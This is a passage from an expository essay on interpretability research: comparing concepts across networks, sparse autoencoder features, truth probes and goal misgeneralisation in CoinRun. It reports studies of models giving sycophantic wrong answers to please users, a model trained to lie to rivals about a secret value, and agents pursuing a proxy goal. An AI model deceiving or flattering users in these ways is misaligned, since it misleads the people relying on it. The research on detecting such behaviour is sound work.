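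Distances matter for a concept's borderline cases. A network typically classifies by drawing a boundary through the space of activations, and two networks could give the multi-stemmed hazel the same neighbours but place it on opposite sides of the boundary.

A small collection of pictures can also make networks look more alike than they are. Among 1,024 Wikipedia pictures, the nearest neighbour of an oak might be a country house because the collection contains nothing closer. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) looked for neighbours of the same 1,024 pictures in collections of up to 15 million. For one image network and one language model, the score with k = 10 neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. When they instead set k to 1% of the collection's size, agreement stayed roughly stable. The two kinds of network therefore share coarse categories but arrange the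 members of a category differently. For a picture of a car, the nearest neighbour in the image network might be a car in the same pose, while in the language model it might be a caption about the same model of car.

On this view, the "local" agreement that survived the correction by Gröger and colleagues is fairly coarse too, since ten neighbours out of a thousand span a broad category. But Koepke and colleagues also found that networks of the same kind, such as two image networks, still agreed in the larger collections. This gives more support to the idea that two image networks have the same concept of a tree, although the extra pictures came from the web and probably showed mostly ordinary things.

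Some similarity may have little to do with learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights and found that untrained models with random weights had more similar representations than trained ones. This suggests that the similarity comes from their common architecture. Among trained models, similarity was greatest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed.

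There are also philosophical objections. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations of different kinds of data align, but finds it unclear what they are supposed to be converging towards, because the world's statistics are not a representation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the disjunction problem, which bears directly on extensions. Suppose a state inside a network becomes active for oaks and for plastic Christmas trees. It could represent trees and respond to the plastic ones by mistake, or it could represent "tree or imitation tree" and make no mistake. Finding a matching state in another network doesn't show which of these it represents.

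### A theorem about hard tasks

*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) gives a mathematical argument for convergence. It starts from the idea that the harder a task is, the fewer solutions it has, so any two solutions should be more alike. The paper distinguishes weak alignment, where a linear formula converts one network's activations into the other's, from strong alignment, where individual units match except for a change of scale. Weak alignment could hold even if every unit in one network corresponded to a mixture of units in the other.

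Their central result is that weak alignment can force strong alignment. Each unit applies a fixed function that bends its output, for instance by replacing negative values with zero. If two networks match linearly both before and after this step, the bends must fall in the same places, which links individual units in one network to units in the other. If a layer of the first network has d units, and any network of that design must use at least m units in that layer to solve the task, then at least a fraction m/d of the layer's units must have a match in the second network. For example, if a layer has 1,000 units and the task requires at least 700, at least 70% of them match.

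A further theorem assumes a linear match between two networks only at the last layer. If both networks are minimal (roughly, no layer contains redundant units), their earlier layers also match linearly, except for a vanishingly small set of possible weights. Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether real networks are minimal enough, and whether training might lead to the exceptional weights.

Contravariance concerns two networks that solve the same task, whereas the Platonic hypothesis concerns networks with different tasks in the same world. Like the theorem about natural latents, the contravariance theorem gives a strong conclusion within a limited domain. It defines alignment only on the task's inputs, so if two networks classify photographs of forests, it doesn't guarantee that their representations will align on plastic palms.

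### Looking for a single concept

A score for a whole layer mixes "tree" with everything else that the layer represents. Individual units are not much easier to interpret, because one unit may respond to things as different as cats and cars. A sparse autoencoder is a tool for breaking activations into features that are easier to name. It is a small additional network, trained on the activations of the network under study. From a list of activations x, it computes a longer list of features,

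a = ReLU(Wx + b),

where W and b contain adjustable weights and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It then reconstructs x from a. Training reduces the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total activity of the features, so only a few features are active for any one input. A common variant, called Top-K, instead keeps the K largest features and sets the others to zero. Researchers usually name a feature by looking for a pattern in the inputs that activate it most strongly.

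*Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025, cited in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, 2026) reports the result stated in its title, which complicates any comparison between networks. If a researcher finds a "tree" feature in one network but not in another, the difference could come from the autoencoders. A fair comparison would first train several autoencoders on each network to see how much the features vary within the same network.

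Naming a feature after its strongest inputs also leaves its edges unexamined. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, deal with this by treating both concepts and features as sets. The human concept is the set of inputs that people would put under the word, and the feature's set contains every input that activates it. They define three degrees of match:

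- **Detection** requires the feature to be active on every member of the concept. It may be active on other things too, so a feature for all plants would detect "tree".
- **Separation** requires the feature to be active on the members and on nothing else, within a given collection of data. A feature could pick out exactly the trees in a set of forest photographs and still respond to a plastic palm.
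- **Approximation** requires the two sets to nearly coincide across the whole space of possible activations, including regions where the collection has no data.

Only approximation deals with cases unlike the data. In a standard autoencoder, the inputs that activate a feature all lie on one side of a flat boundary, so a single feature can't pick out a concept that has neighbours on all sides. Several features can do it together if the researcher counts only inputs that activate all of them. Zhang and colleagues tested this on artificial clusters of points using the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect match and falls when members are missed or non-members are included. For one surrounded cluster, the score rose from 0.405 with one feature to 0.887 with seven. These figures come from the best of ten seeds, so a typical autoencoder might do worse.

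A further test covered 36 autoencoders trained on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. The concepts were first letters, such as "begins with s", so membership was never in dispute. The feature chosen for each letter was the most selective one that was active on at least 70% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) beginning with that letter. The set of tokens on which the feature was active closely matched the concept in only 5% of cases. The feature for "b", for example, was also active on "getBean" and "listBox". A rule describing that feature scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but only 0.55 on the model's whole vocabulary, so the good result on a sample hid many errors elsewhere.

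Features also failed to activate on clear members of a concept. In one Top-K autoencoder, the "s" feature was inactive on 682 tokens that begin with s. On 306 of them, a feature for the fragment "st" was active instead. This is called feature absorption, where a feature that seems to track a broad concept is inactive on some members because narrower features cover them. The autoencoder allows only limited activity, and activating both features would use more of it. The "s" feature often had a positive value on the 682 tokens, but it stayed inactive because K other features had larger values.

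A "tree" feature might not activate on palms because a separate "palm" feature covers them. Anyone who used the "tree" feature to find trees would then miss the palms, even if the network treated palms as trees in everything it did. So when a feature doesn't activate on some examples, the network's concept may still include them.

### Human categories, odd ones out and unfamiliar images

Other researchers compare a network's activations with human judgments. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) used 1,049 items in 34 categories, taken from the lists of Rosch and of McCloskey and Glucksberg. They recorded the activations for each item in more than 40 language models, then used an algorithm to sort the items by their activations into as many groups as people use. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match with the human categories, the groups scored about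 0.55 at the models' best layers. BERT, an older and much smaller model, scored 0.60.

The models did much worse on typicality. Shani and colleagues measured how close each item's activations were to those of its category name, for example "robin" to "bird", and compared the result with human ratings. The correlation was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most models of the kind that powers chatbots. The grouping and typicality tests use different scales, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Closeness is also an indirect measure of typicality, because it can reflect how people use the words as well as what the words refer to. Still, the results suggest that models can form roughly the same groups as people without ranking the members' typicality as people do. The results don't show how the models treat disputed members, such as whether they count bookends as furniture, because the sorting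 put every item in some group.

Comparisons with people can also reveal errors that networks share. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) describes work at Google DeepMind in which people and image networks chose the odd one out of three pictures. Given a tapir, a sheep and a birthday cake, people and networks all chose the cake. Given a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people chose the starfish, but most of the networks chose the cat, apparently because of superficial features such as background colour and texture. The researchers found similar mismatches in many types of image network. A score that compared two of these networks only with each other would count their shared mistake as agreement.

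The team tried to correct the networks with an existing collection of millions of human odd-one-out choices, but these covered only a few thousand pictures, too few to retrain a large network without damaging its other skills. So they trained a small add-on to one network and used the adapted network to generate millions of human-like choices for a million other pictures. Networks fine-tuned on those choices agreed with people substantially more often. They also did better when the type of picture changed, and were less certain about the choices that took people longer. This shows that people's judgments can improve how a network organises pictures. But the odd-one-out task, like Marti and colleagues' questions, measures similarity, not membership.

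In *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026) averaged the activations of two ImageNet-trained image networks over 100 pictures of each concept, then measured how far individual pictures departed from their concept's average. Pictures of cats, dogs and cars stayed close to their own averages, and cats were closer to dogs than to cars. Pictures of rangoli, a South Asian decorative art, and pictures taken through microscopes were much less consistent. ImageNet has no label for either, so the networks could only give them labels for other things. The five most common labels covered between 37% and 63% of these pictures, compared with 89% to 99% for the familiar concepts. Rangoli designs may also vary more than cats do, which could explain part of the difference.

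Ponde and colleagues compared pairs of topics in two language models, BERT and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, using 100 sentences per topic. They divided the average distance between sentences on different topics by the average distance between sentences on the same topic, so a ratio of 1 means no separation between the topics.

| Pair of topics | GPT-OSS-20B | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science and Shakespeare | 1.406 | 1.487 |
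| Information security and theory of computation | 1.358 | 1.505 |
| Hateful and non-hateful tweets | 1.012 | 1.012 |

Ponde and colleagues interpret this to mean that separation weakens as concepts become harder for people to tell apart. The middle row supports that only for GPT-OSS-20B, since BERT's ratio rose slightly for the more closely related pair. The drop in the last row is large in both models, but it may have another cause. All the tweets came from one collection about the 2020 US election, chosen so that the two groups would share a subject and style, whereas computer science and Shakespeare differ in both. The models may separate sentences mostly by subject and style, in which case even an undisputed distinction among those tweets might have scored close to 1. Even with a ratio near 1, a classifier could still tell the groups apart by using a few relevant directions and ignoring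 the rest.

The identical value of 1.012 for the two models is not evidence that they classify the same tweets as hateful. Ponde and colleagues examined each network separately, and two networks can have equally unclear boundaries for a concept while placing different cases inside them.

### From similar activations to similar extensions

Two networks can have identical activations and still classify cases differently. Suppose both represented each plant by only its height and woodiness. Every similarity measure would give a perfect score, but if one network's final layer used only height and the other's used only woodiness, they would disagree on half the plants in the garden centre. Conversely, Koepke and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which networks behaved alike although their representations didn't match.

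Averaging adds a further problem, because ordinary inputs are mostly central cases. Suppose ten of 1,000 photographs show oddities such as petrified trunks and plastic trees, and two networks share nine out of ten neighbours for every ordinary photograph but none for the oddities. Their score is 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891, so complete disagreement about the oddities lowers it by less than 0.01. A high score is therefore reasonable evidence that networks organise central cases alike, but almost no evidence about how they organise the rest of the concept's extension.

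One remedy is to give more weight to cases near the boundary. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) weights each case by p(1 − p), where p is the probability that a network assigns to "yes", so a case at p = 0.5 counts about 25 times as much as one at p = 0.99. The paper applies this weighting to conflicts between the concepts people use and the features a network has learned. In its example, a traveller knows only the distances to the North and South Poles and expects one to grow as the other shrinks. The hidden concept of depth upsets this relation on a round Earth, where going deeper underground shortens both distances, but not on a flat Earth. In 50 simulations of each world, the boundary-weighted measure distinguished the two, but an ordinary similarity measure did not.

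These simulations compared concepts within one network, so the method would need adapting to compare concepts across two. It also takes its boundary cases from the training data, and a plastic palm that a network confidently calls a tree would have very little weight in the comparison. To learn how a network treats novel cases, researchers have to test it on them. For example, they can train a probe on activations for simple true and false sentences and then test it on more unusual ones.

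## Probes trained on simple cases and tested on unusual ones

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a network's activations. Truth is a convenient property to test because researchers can easily produce thousands of undisputed examples. "The city of Paris is in France" is a central case of a true sentence. Less central cases of truth and falsehood include negated sentences, facts about fictional characters, and sycophantic wrong answers from a chatbot.

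### How a probe learns a direction

To train a truth probe, a researcher runs a language model on many sentences labelled true or false and records its activations at one layer, usually at the end of each sentence. Let h be the list of activations for one sentence and μ the average list over all the training sentences. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use the formula

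p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)).

The probe works like a single unit of a network. The vector w holds one adjustable weight for each activation, and σ turns the weighted sum into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w until true sentences get high probabilities and false ones get low ones. The language model doesn't change. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe's score depends only on how far along that direction a sentence's activations lie.

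Researchers usually report the AUROC, which is the chance that the probe scores a random true sentence above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. A probe transfers if it keeps a high AUROC, without retraining, on a kind of sentence absent from its training set. An AUROC near 0 means that the probe ranks almost every false sentence above almost every true one, so the activations still separate the two groups, but w points towards the false sentences instead of the true ones.

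A probe could also score well for reasons largely unrelated to what the model has learned. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) checked for this by replacing the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, with random numbers. On sentences about animals, probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on the randomised model and 1.0 on the real one, so the probes weren't creating the distinction themselves.

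Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, used classifiers that saw only the text to test whether wording alone reveals which sentences are true. The classifiers got 99% right on one set of number comparisons, so a probe's success on that set is weak evidence about the model. They did no better than guessing on sentences about cities. A text classifier trained on number comparisons got only 49% right on Spanish–English translations, whereas probes that Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark published in 2023 got 97%. Wording doesn't explain this transfer, so something in the model's activations must link true comparisons with true translations.

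### One truth direction or many

This kind of transfer suggested that a language model has a single, general truth direction. Bao and colleagues added evidence for this by showing that probes trained only on simple statements did better than chance at recognising both correct answers to exam and trivia questions and accurate summaries of news articles.

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, came to the opposite conclusion. They trained probes on seven sets of questions, covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic. Probes trained on one general-knowledge set also worked on other general-knowledge sets, but transfer between most other pairs of sets was poor. The cosine between probe directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, was below 0.5 for most pairs. When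 they trained probes to use as few activations as possible, most pairs of probes shared less than 15% of those activations.

"Orthogonal" overstates how far apart some of these pairs are. A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, while two random directions in a space of this size (3,584 dimensions) would typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. Marks and Tegmark also probed a different property from Azizian and colleagues. They gave the model prewritten statements, while Azizian and colleagues asked it questions and probed whether its own answers were correct. A model that answers wrongly may lack the correct information, in which case a probe can detect the error only from signs of uncertainty, which could well differ between arithmetic and trivia.

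Azizian and colleagues then trained a probe on six of the sets and tested it on the seventh. It did much worse than a probe trained on the seventh set. A probe trained on all seven sets did nearly as well as the specialised probes, but so did a probe made by adding the seven separate directions. If the directions hardly interfere with one another, their sum works on every set. A joint probe can therefore succeed even when the model has no direction common to all the tasks.

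### Lying to please and lying on request

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) that both camps are partly right. They propose that a model has some directions that separate true from false in every domain, some that do so in several domains, and some that do so in only one. They tested this mainly on Llama-3.3-70B, using five types of truth.

| Type | Example of a true or honest case |
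|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level |
| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C |
| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor |
| Ethical | I told the jury the correct information |

For each type except the ethical one, they used about 600 true statements and 600 false ones. They made the false statements in various ways, such as adding "not", changing a number or substituting a wrong name. The ethical set had 4,000 short descriptions of actions.

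Ying and colleagues also built two sets of lies. For the sycophantic set, they asked the model science and mathematics exam questions to see which answer it gave unprompted. They then asked again on behalf of a user who claimed expertise, such as a PhD in mathematics from Berkeley, and favoured a particular answer. The model switched to the user's answer 8.5% of the time. They paired each of these lies with a case in which the same user asked the same question but favoured the model's original answer. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting agreement.

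In the expectation-inverted set, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. The user now expects falsehoods, so Ying and colleagues count a true statement as a lie.

Probes scored above 0.95 on the kind of data they were trained on, and transferred well among the five types of truth. A probe trained on definitions, for example, scored 0.99 on empirical facts. But probes trained on the five types scored only about 0.55 on the sycophantic and expectation-inverted sets. On the expectation-inverted set, the probes do not seem to have tracked either literal truth, which would have given a score near 0 because the labels are reversed, or what the user had asked for, which would have given a score near 1.

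A single probe trained on all the domains did about as well as the best specialised probes. Ying and colleagues conclude that general directions exist and that training on one domain fails to find them. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) also supports training probes on more than one dataset. In three chat-style models, training on several datasets instead of one raised scores on science and common-sense questions by 23 to 42 points, though scores rose by at most about 5 points in older GPT-2 models.

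The joint probe was trained on examples from every domain it was tested on, so its success doesn't contradict the failure that Azizian and colleagues found on a held-out task. Ying and colleagues warn that new types of deception may evade even a broadly trained probe.

The joint probe also can't be measuring literal truth, because it has to score "Paris is in France" as honest in an ordinary conversation and as dishonest after the instruction to pretend. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, instead labelled a model's answers by the facts, even after telling it that it was "opposite day" and that it should answer every question wrongly. Both teams found a direction that matched their labels, so the activations alone don't determine what "truthful" should mean in this unusual case.

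### When two directions count as the same

Ying and colleagues also explain why truth directions can look unrelated when they aren't. In Llama-3.3-70B, activations at a layer have 8,192 dimensions, but across these sentences they vary appreciably along fewer than 100. A probe's weights along the rest can take almost any value without changing its scores. The ordinary cosine between two directions counts all dimensions equally, so these irrelevant weights can hide a real similarity.

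They propose the Mahalanobis cosine instead:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = (w_Aᵀ Σ w_B) / (√(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) × √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)).

The matrix Σ records how much each activation varies across the test data and how the activations vary together, so the formula gives little weight to dimensions along which the data hardly vary. Suppose the data have two independent dimensions, with variances of 100 and 0.01, and the probes are w_A = (1, 10) and w_B = (1, −10). The two probes give almost the same scores, and their Mahalanobis cosine is (100 − 1)/(100 + 1), or 0.98, although their ordinary cosine of −99/101, or −0.98, makes them look like near opposites.

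Across pairs of datasets, the Mahalanobis cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. This is not very surprising, because the Mahalanobis cosine is equivalent to the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If probe B is nearly perfect on its own domain and probe A gives similar scores there, A must do well too. Calculating the Mahalanobis cosine requires a probe already trained on the new domain, so it can't predict transfer to a domain without labels. The result does show that a low ordinary cosine is poor evidence for separate concepts of truth, but it doesn't cast doubt on the transfer failures that Azizian and colleagues measured directly.

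Removing the shared directions gives better evidence that separate ones exist. Ying and colleagues trained a joint probe, deleted its direction from the activations, trained another on what remained, and repeated this several times. The first direction classified between 85% and 100% of cases correctly, depending on the domain. After the shared directions were removed, new probes trained on single domains still worked in those domains but were close to chance elsewhere. So the model has both shared and domain-specific information about truth.

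### How the directions differ between models

The distance between sycophantic lies and other falsehoods depends partly on how a model was trained. A base model is trained only to predict text, while a chat model is trained further to behave as an assistant. Probes trained on the non-ethical types of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of two Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion weights. In the chat versions, they scored 0.62 and 0.59. Ying and colleagues saw the same change in Qwen models, but only when they penalised large probe weights more heavily. They suggest that this separation may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but they did not test whether it causes the behaviour.

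Chat models also differ from one another in how well probes transfer. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compares sycophancy about facts with sycophancy about opinions. In both models tested, probes trained to distinguish sycophantic from honest answers scored above 0.90 on the kind of sycophancy they were trained on. When the researchers tested each probe on the other kind, scores fell by 0.06 to 0.07 in Gemma-3-12B but by 0.22 to 0.30 in Llama-3.1-8B. Gemma appears to represent the two kinds more like a single concept than Llama does.

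A probe trained on one model can fail on another even if both represent a concept similarly, because their activations may use different coordinates. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) reports a direct transfer test between two unrelated models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. Truth scores from Vicuna's probes correlated at only 0.10 with those from Mistral's own. Rotating one model's probe directions to align with the other's improved the match, but not to the level found between models that share an ancestor. The two models therefore appear to share part of their representation of truth.

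### Negation, depth and capability

Negated sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia" differ only mildly from the central case, because only their grammar is unusual. Poulis and colleagues trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on plain sentences about cities, then tested them on negated ones. The probes were almost perfect on plain sentences by layer 4 of 32, but between layers 4 and 10 they scored close to 0 on negated sentences, classifying true ones as false and false ones as true. Probes trained the same way in the middle layers worked on both.

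A probe trained on an early layer may have learned only to detect whether a city and country match. That rule works for every plain sentence in the training set, but it would also label "Paris is not in France" as true. Poulis and colleagues found a pattern consistent with this when they compared a direction that reverses under negation with one that doesn't. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation and the stable one for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about a third, and in deeper layers the stable direction accounted for the larger share.

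Bao and colleagues had attributed the same kind of failure to the model's limited capability. They trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on negated versions of those statements. The probes transferred on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B and all six in the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-70B. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a lenient standard.

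The two explanations are compatible. Bao and colleagues read Llama-3.1-8B at layer 12 or 13, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions evenly matched, so one would expect partial success there. More capable models might complete the change earlier or more thoroughly, but Poulis and colleagues tested no model with more than 9 billion weights. Size alone is not enough, since Garg quotes results from Marks and Tegmark in which a probe trained on plain city sentences classified 75% of negated ones correctly in Llama-2-13B, but only 37% in the larger Llama-2-70B.

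Probes also do poorly on some other unusual cases, even in the deeper layers. A sentence such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities, requires the model to keep count. Probes trained on such sentences scored 0.82 on them. Probes trained on lists of two cities, where checking each city separately is enough, scored 0.57 on the longer lists. Poulis and colleagues found that putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact rotated the truth direction by almost 90 degrees in many layers. The question also helped some probes transfer. For example, probes trained on two-step sums did poorly on city facts without the question but scored 0.96 with it.

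### Chess concepts on unfamiliar boards

Experts largely agree on the concepts used in chess, and positions can be made unfamiliar without changing the rules. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studies a network with 270 million weights that plays standard chess at grandmaster level without searching ahead. Its play drops close to amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-row pieces at the start, making memorised openings useless.

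They trained probes for six strategic concepts, including the knight outpost (a knight on a strong, protected square in enemy territory). The standard positions came from an existing collection of 1,500. For Chess960, strong players labelled 240 positions, 40 per concept, and chose clear examples. The test positions were therefore novel but not borderline. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the best of three kinds of probe.

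| Concept | Trained and tested on standard chess | Trained on standard chess, tested on Chess960 | Trained and tested on Chess960 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a, b and c pawns | 83 | 77 | 74 |
| Advancing the f, g and h pawns | 85 | 76 | 69 |
| Control of the centre | 77 | 73 | 75 |
| Knight outposts | 84 | 72 | 72 |
| Open files and diagonals | 78 | 71 | 66 |
| Pawn play in the centre | 86 | 75 | 76 |

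The paper's abstract reports a 10–20% drop in Chess960, but its results show drops of roughly 1 to 12 percentage points across all three kinds of probe. Much of what the probes learned from standard chess therefore carried over. Lomasov and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that the network memorised patterns instead of learning the concepts.

Accuracy also fell with depth, from about 80–85% in the early layers to 50–65% at layer 15 of 18. Lomasov and colleagues describe this as a shift from human-like to alien thinking. A simpler possible explanation is that deeper layers preserve less of the raw board. The early layers are close to it, so a probe may be able to find an advanced pawn from the board itself, much as Garg's classifiers could judge number comparisons from their wording. Deeper layers need to keep only what helps choose a move. A probe trained on the raw board would show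 how much of the early accuracy comes from the network itself.

### Three explanations of a failed transfer

When a probe fails on unusual cases, the model may have several concepts where the researcher has one. The domain-specific truth directions that remained after the shared ones were removed support this explanation. A model's concept might also change with context. Lampinen and colleagues fitted a factuality direction that still worked on opposite day, then gave Gemma 3 27B a scripted conversation in which a chatbot talks about chakras and ends by calling itself a god. Answers to basic science questions stayed where they were along the direction, but false answers to questions about chakras moved to the "factual" side. The effect was weaker in a model with 12 billion weights and slight in one with 4 billion. Plainly fictional stories also had little effect.

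Lampinen and colleagues think the model was playing a role rather than changing its beliefs. Yet role-play doesn't always move a truth probe much. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B to speak as historical figures such as Darwin. The model adopted the right identity 98% of the time. But falsehoods the figure would have believed, such as the claim that an aether carries light, moved only 5% of the way from the probe's average for false statements to its average for true ones. The studies used different models and set up the role differently, so it remains unclear when playing a role changes a model's representation as well as its words.

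Another explanation is that the model has the concept but the probe found the wrong direction. Jayabahu (2026) demonstrates this in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, training Gemma-2-9B to report a secret value, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the true value and the answer the model is supposed to give are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could learn to track either one. Such a probe scored 0.006 on conversations with rivals, while a probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations.

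From the first score alone, a researcher might have concluded that the model was hiding the truth or no longer represented it. The second probe had about twice as many examples and may have been reading a copy of the prompt, which stated the secret value, but the information was still in the model. Probes can be underspecified just as networks can. In another of Jayabahu's tests, on Llama-3.1-8B, two probes were both perfect on conversations with allies but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same conversations with rivals.

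Ordinary true and false sentences leave a similar ambiguity between what is true and what sounds true. To separate the two, *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) uses surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury is longer than its year. The researchers gave models examples in which truth and plausibility coincide, then tested them on claims where the two conflict. As training went on, the models switched back and forth between answering by truth and answering by plausibility instead of steadily improving.

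Retraining a probe on the unusual cases can help decide between these explanations. If the new probe succeeds, the information was present and the old direction missed it. Retraining on Chess960 positions mostly didn't help, which suggests that the concepts are harder to read in those positions. But there were only 40 positions per concept, so the retrained probes may have had too little data.

A probe can find a direction that the model doesn't use. Researchers test for this by steering, which means adding the direction to the model's activations and seeing whether the output changes. Ying and colleagues steered Llama-8B on 1,024 factual questions and compared the probabilities of the correct answer and a wrong answer of the same type. Domain-specific truth directions raised the odds of the correct answer by about 5% on average, while the general truth direction lowered them by about 7%.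 A direction specific to sycophancy lowered them even more, so the general direction may have failed because it mixes sycophancy with factual truth. These effects were small and rarely changed which of the two answers was more probable.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found a similar mismatch in three models. In 59 of 60 combinations tested, the direction that best detected truthfulness or sentiment differed from the one that best steered it. Lampinen and colleagues found cases where the same intervention had opposite effects at different points in a conversation. So even a probe that transfers perfectly may poorly predict what the model will do with an unusual case. Testing the model's outputs directly avoids this problem. The results are easiest to interpret when researchers design the training data so that they know which rules fit it.

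## Networks trained on data that two rules fit equally well

In the plant example, a height rule and a wood rule could both fit all the training data. Researchers can create this situation on purpose by choosing two rules and training many networks only on cases where the rules give the same answer. They then test the networks on cases where the answers differ. Repeating the training with different random seeds shows whether the outcome depends on chance.

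### One hundred copies of BERT

An influential early experiment used training data that nobody had designed to be ambiguous. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. For each pair, the model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. All 100 copies started from the same pre-trained BERT and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small classifier that turns BERT's activations into an answer.

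On ordinary data, the copies agreed about most cases but disagreed about some borderline ones. Every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out MNLI pairs, and any two copies gave the same answer to 93.1% of the pairs on average. All 100 copies were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs, and all were wrong on 526. On eight pairs, exactly half the copies were right. For one of these eight, the copies had to judge whether a man who studies tiny jewelled gears is examining decorated gears, which people might dispute too.

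McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to answer "implies" whenever all the words of the second sentence also appear in the first. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on five kinds of pair for which this shortcut gives the wrong answer. Random guessing would get 50% right.

| First sentence | Second sentence, which does not follow | Worst copy | Average | Best copy |
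|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor visited the lawyer | The lawyer visited the doctor | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| The tourist by the manager saw the artists | The artists saw the manager | 4 | 41 | 76 |
| The actors saw the author who the judge advised | The author saw the judge | 9 | 33 | 67 |
| The doctors saw the athlete and the judge | The athlete saw the judge | 12 | 45 | 72 |
| The student was stopped by the doctor | The student stopped the doctor | 0 | 1 | 4 |

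The worst copies' answers matched the shortcut almost exactly, while the best copies usually took account of grammar. But every copy failed on the cases in the last row. Random variation in fine-tuning can't explain a mistake that all 100 copies made, so the cause must be something they shared, such as the MNLI data or the original BERT.

The copies seem to differ in which of two kinds of solution they learned, not just in how skilled they are. The 2023 paper *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* describes follow-up work on the same 100 copies. If every possible setting of the weights is a place on a map, with the loss as its altitude, the copies that used grammar lie in one valley and those that relied on shared words lie in another.

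### An agent that runs past the coin

The same ambiguity can affect how a network acts as well as how it labels things. In reinforcement learning, a network called an agent chooses actions, and training makes the actions that lead to reward more likely. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts each level on the left and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns 10 points and ends the level, and nothing else earns points. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward.

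The researchers then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agent still avoided obstacles and enemies, but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent's skills carry over to the new levels, but it uses them to pursue something other than the intended goal. They contrast this with a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

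An agent that ignores the coin will still often bump into it. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a program that only ran and jumped to the right. Even this small advantage may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding hazards.

The agent's behaviour fits "go right", but it also fits "go to the wall". Langosco and colleagues tested this with a wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went straight through every time. But the system also contained a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the agent's training. Its estimate peaked when the agent was just in front of the wall and hardly changed when a coin was visible. So the agent and the critic had learned different substitutes for the coin from the same levels.

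A small number of conflicting examples was enough to change the outcome. When 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent went for the coin far more often in the new levels. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), scattering the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough. Small changes were less effective in a related experiment, in which agents looked for cheese in a maze. Agents trained with the cheese always in the top right corner went there even when the cheese was elsewhere. Varying the cheese's position in training helped, but the agents continued to favour the corner until the cheese could appear over quite a large area.

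Langosco and colleagues found the same behaviour in CoinRun with several seeds. This makes it harder to test for underspecification by retraining with new seeds. The CoinRun data fitted both rules equally well, yet training kept producing agents that went right, perhaps because a direction is easier to learn than what a coin looks like. So when all copies fail in the same way, the cause may be a bias in the training method rather than a cue that improved performance on the training data.

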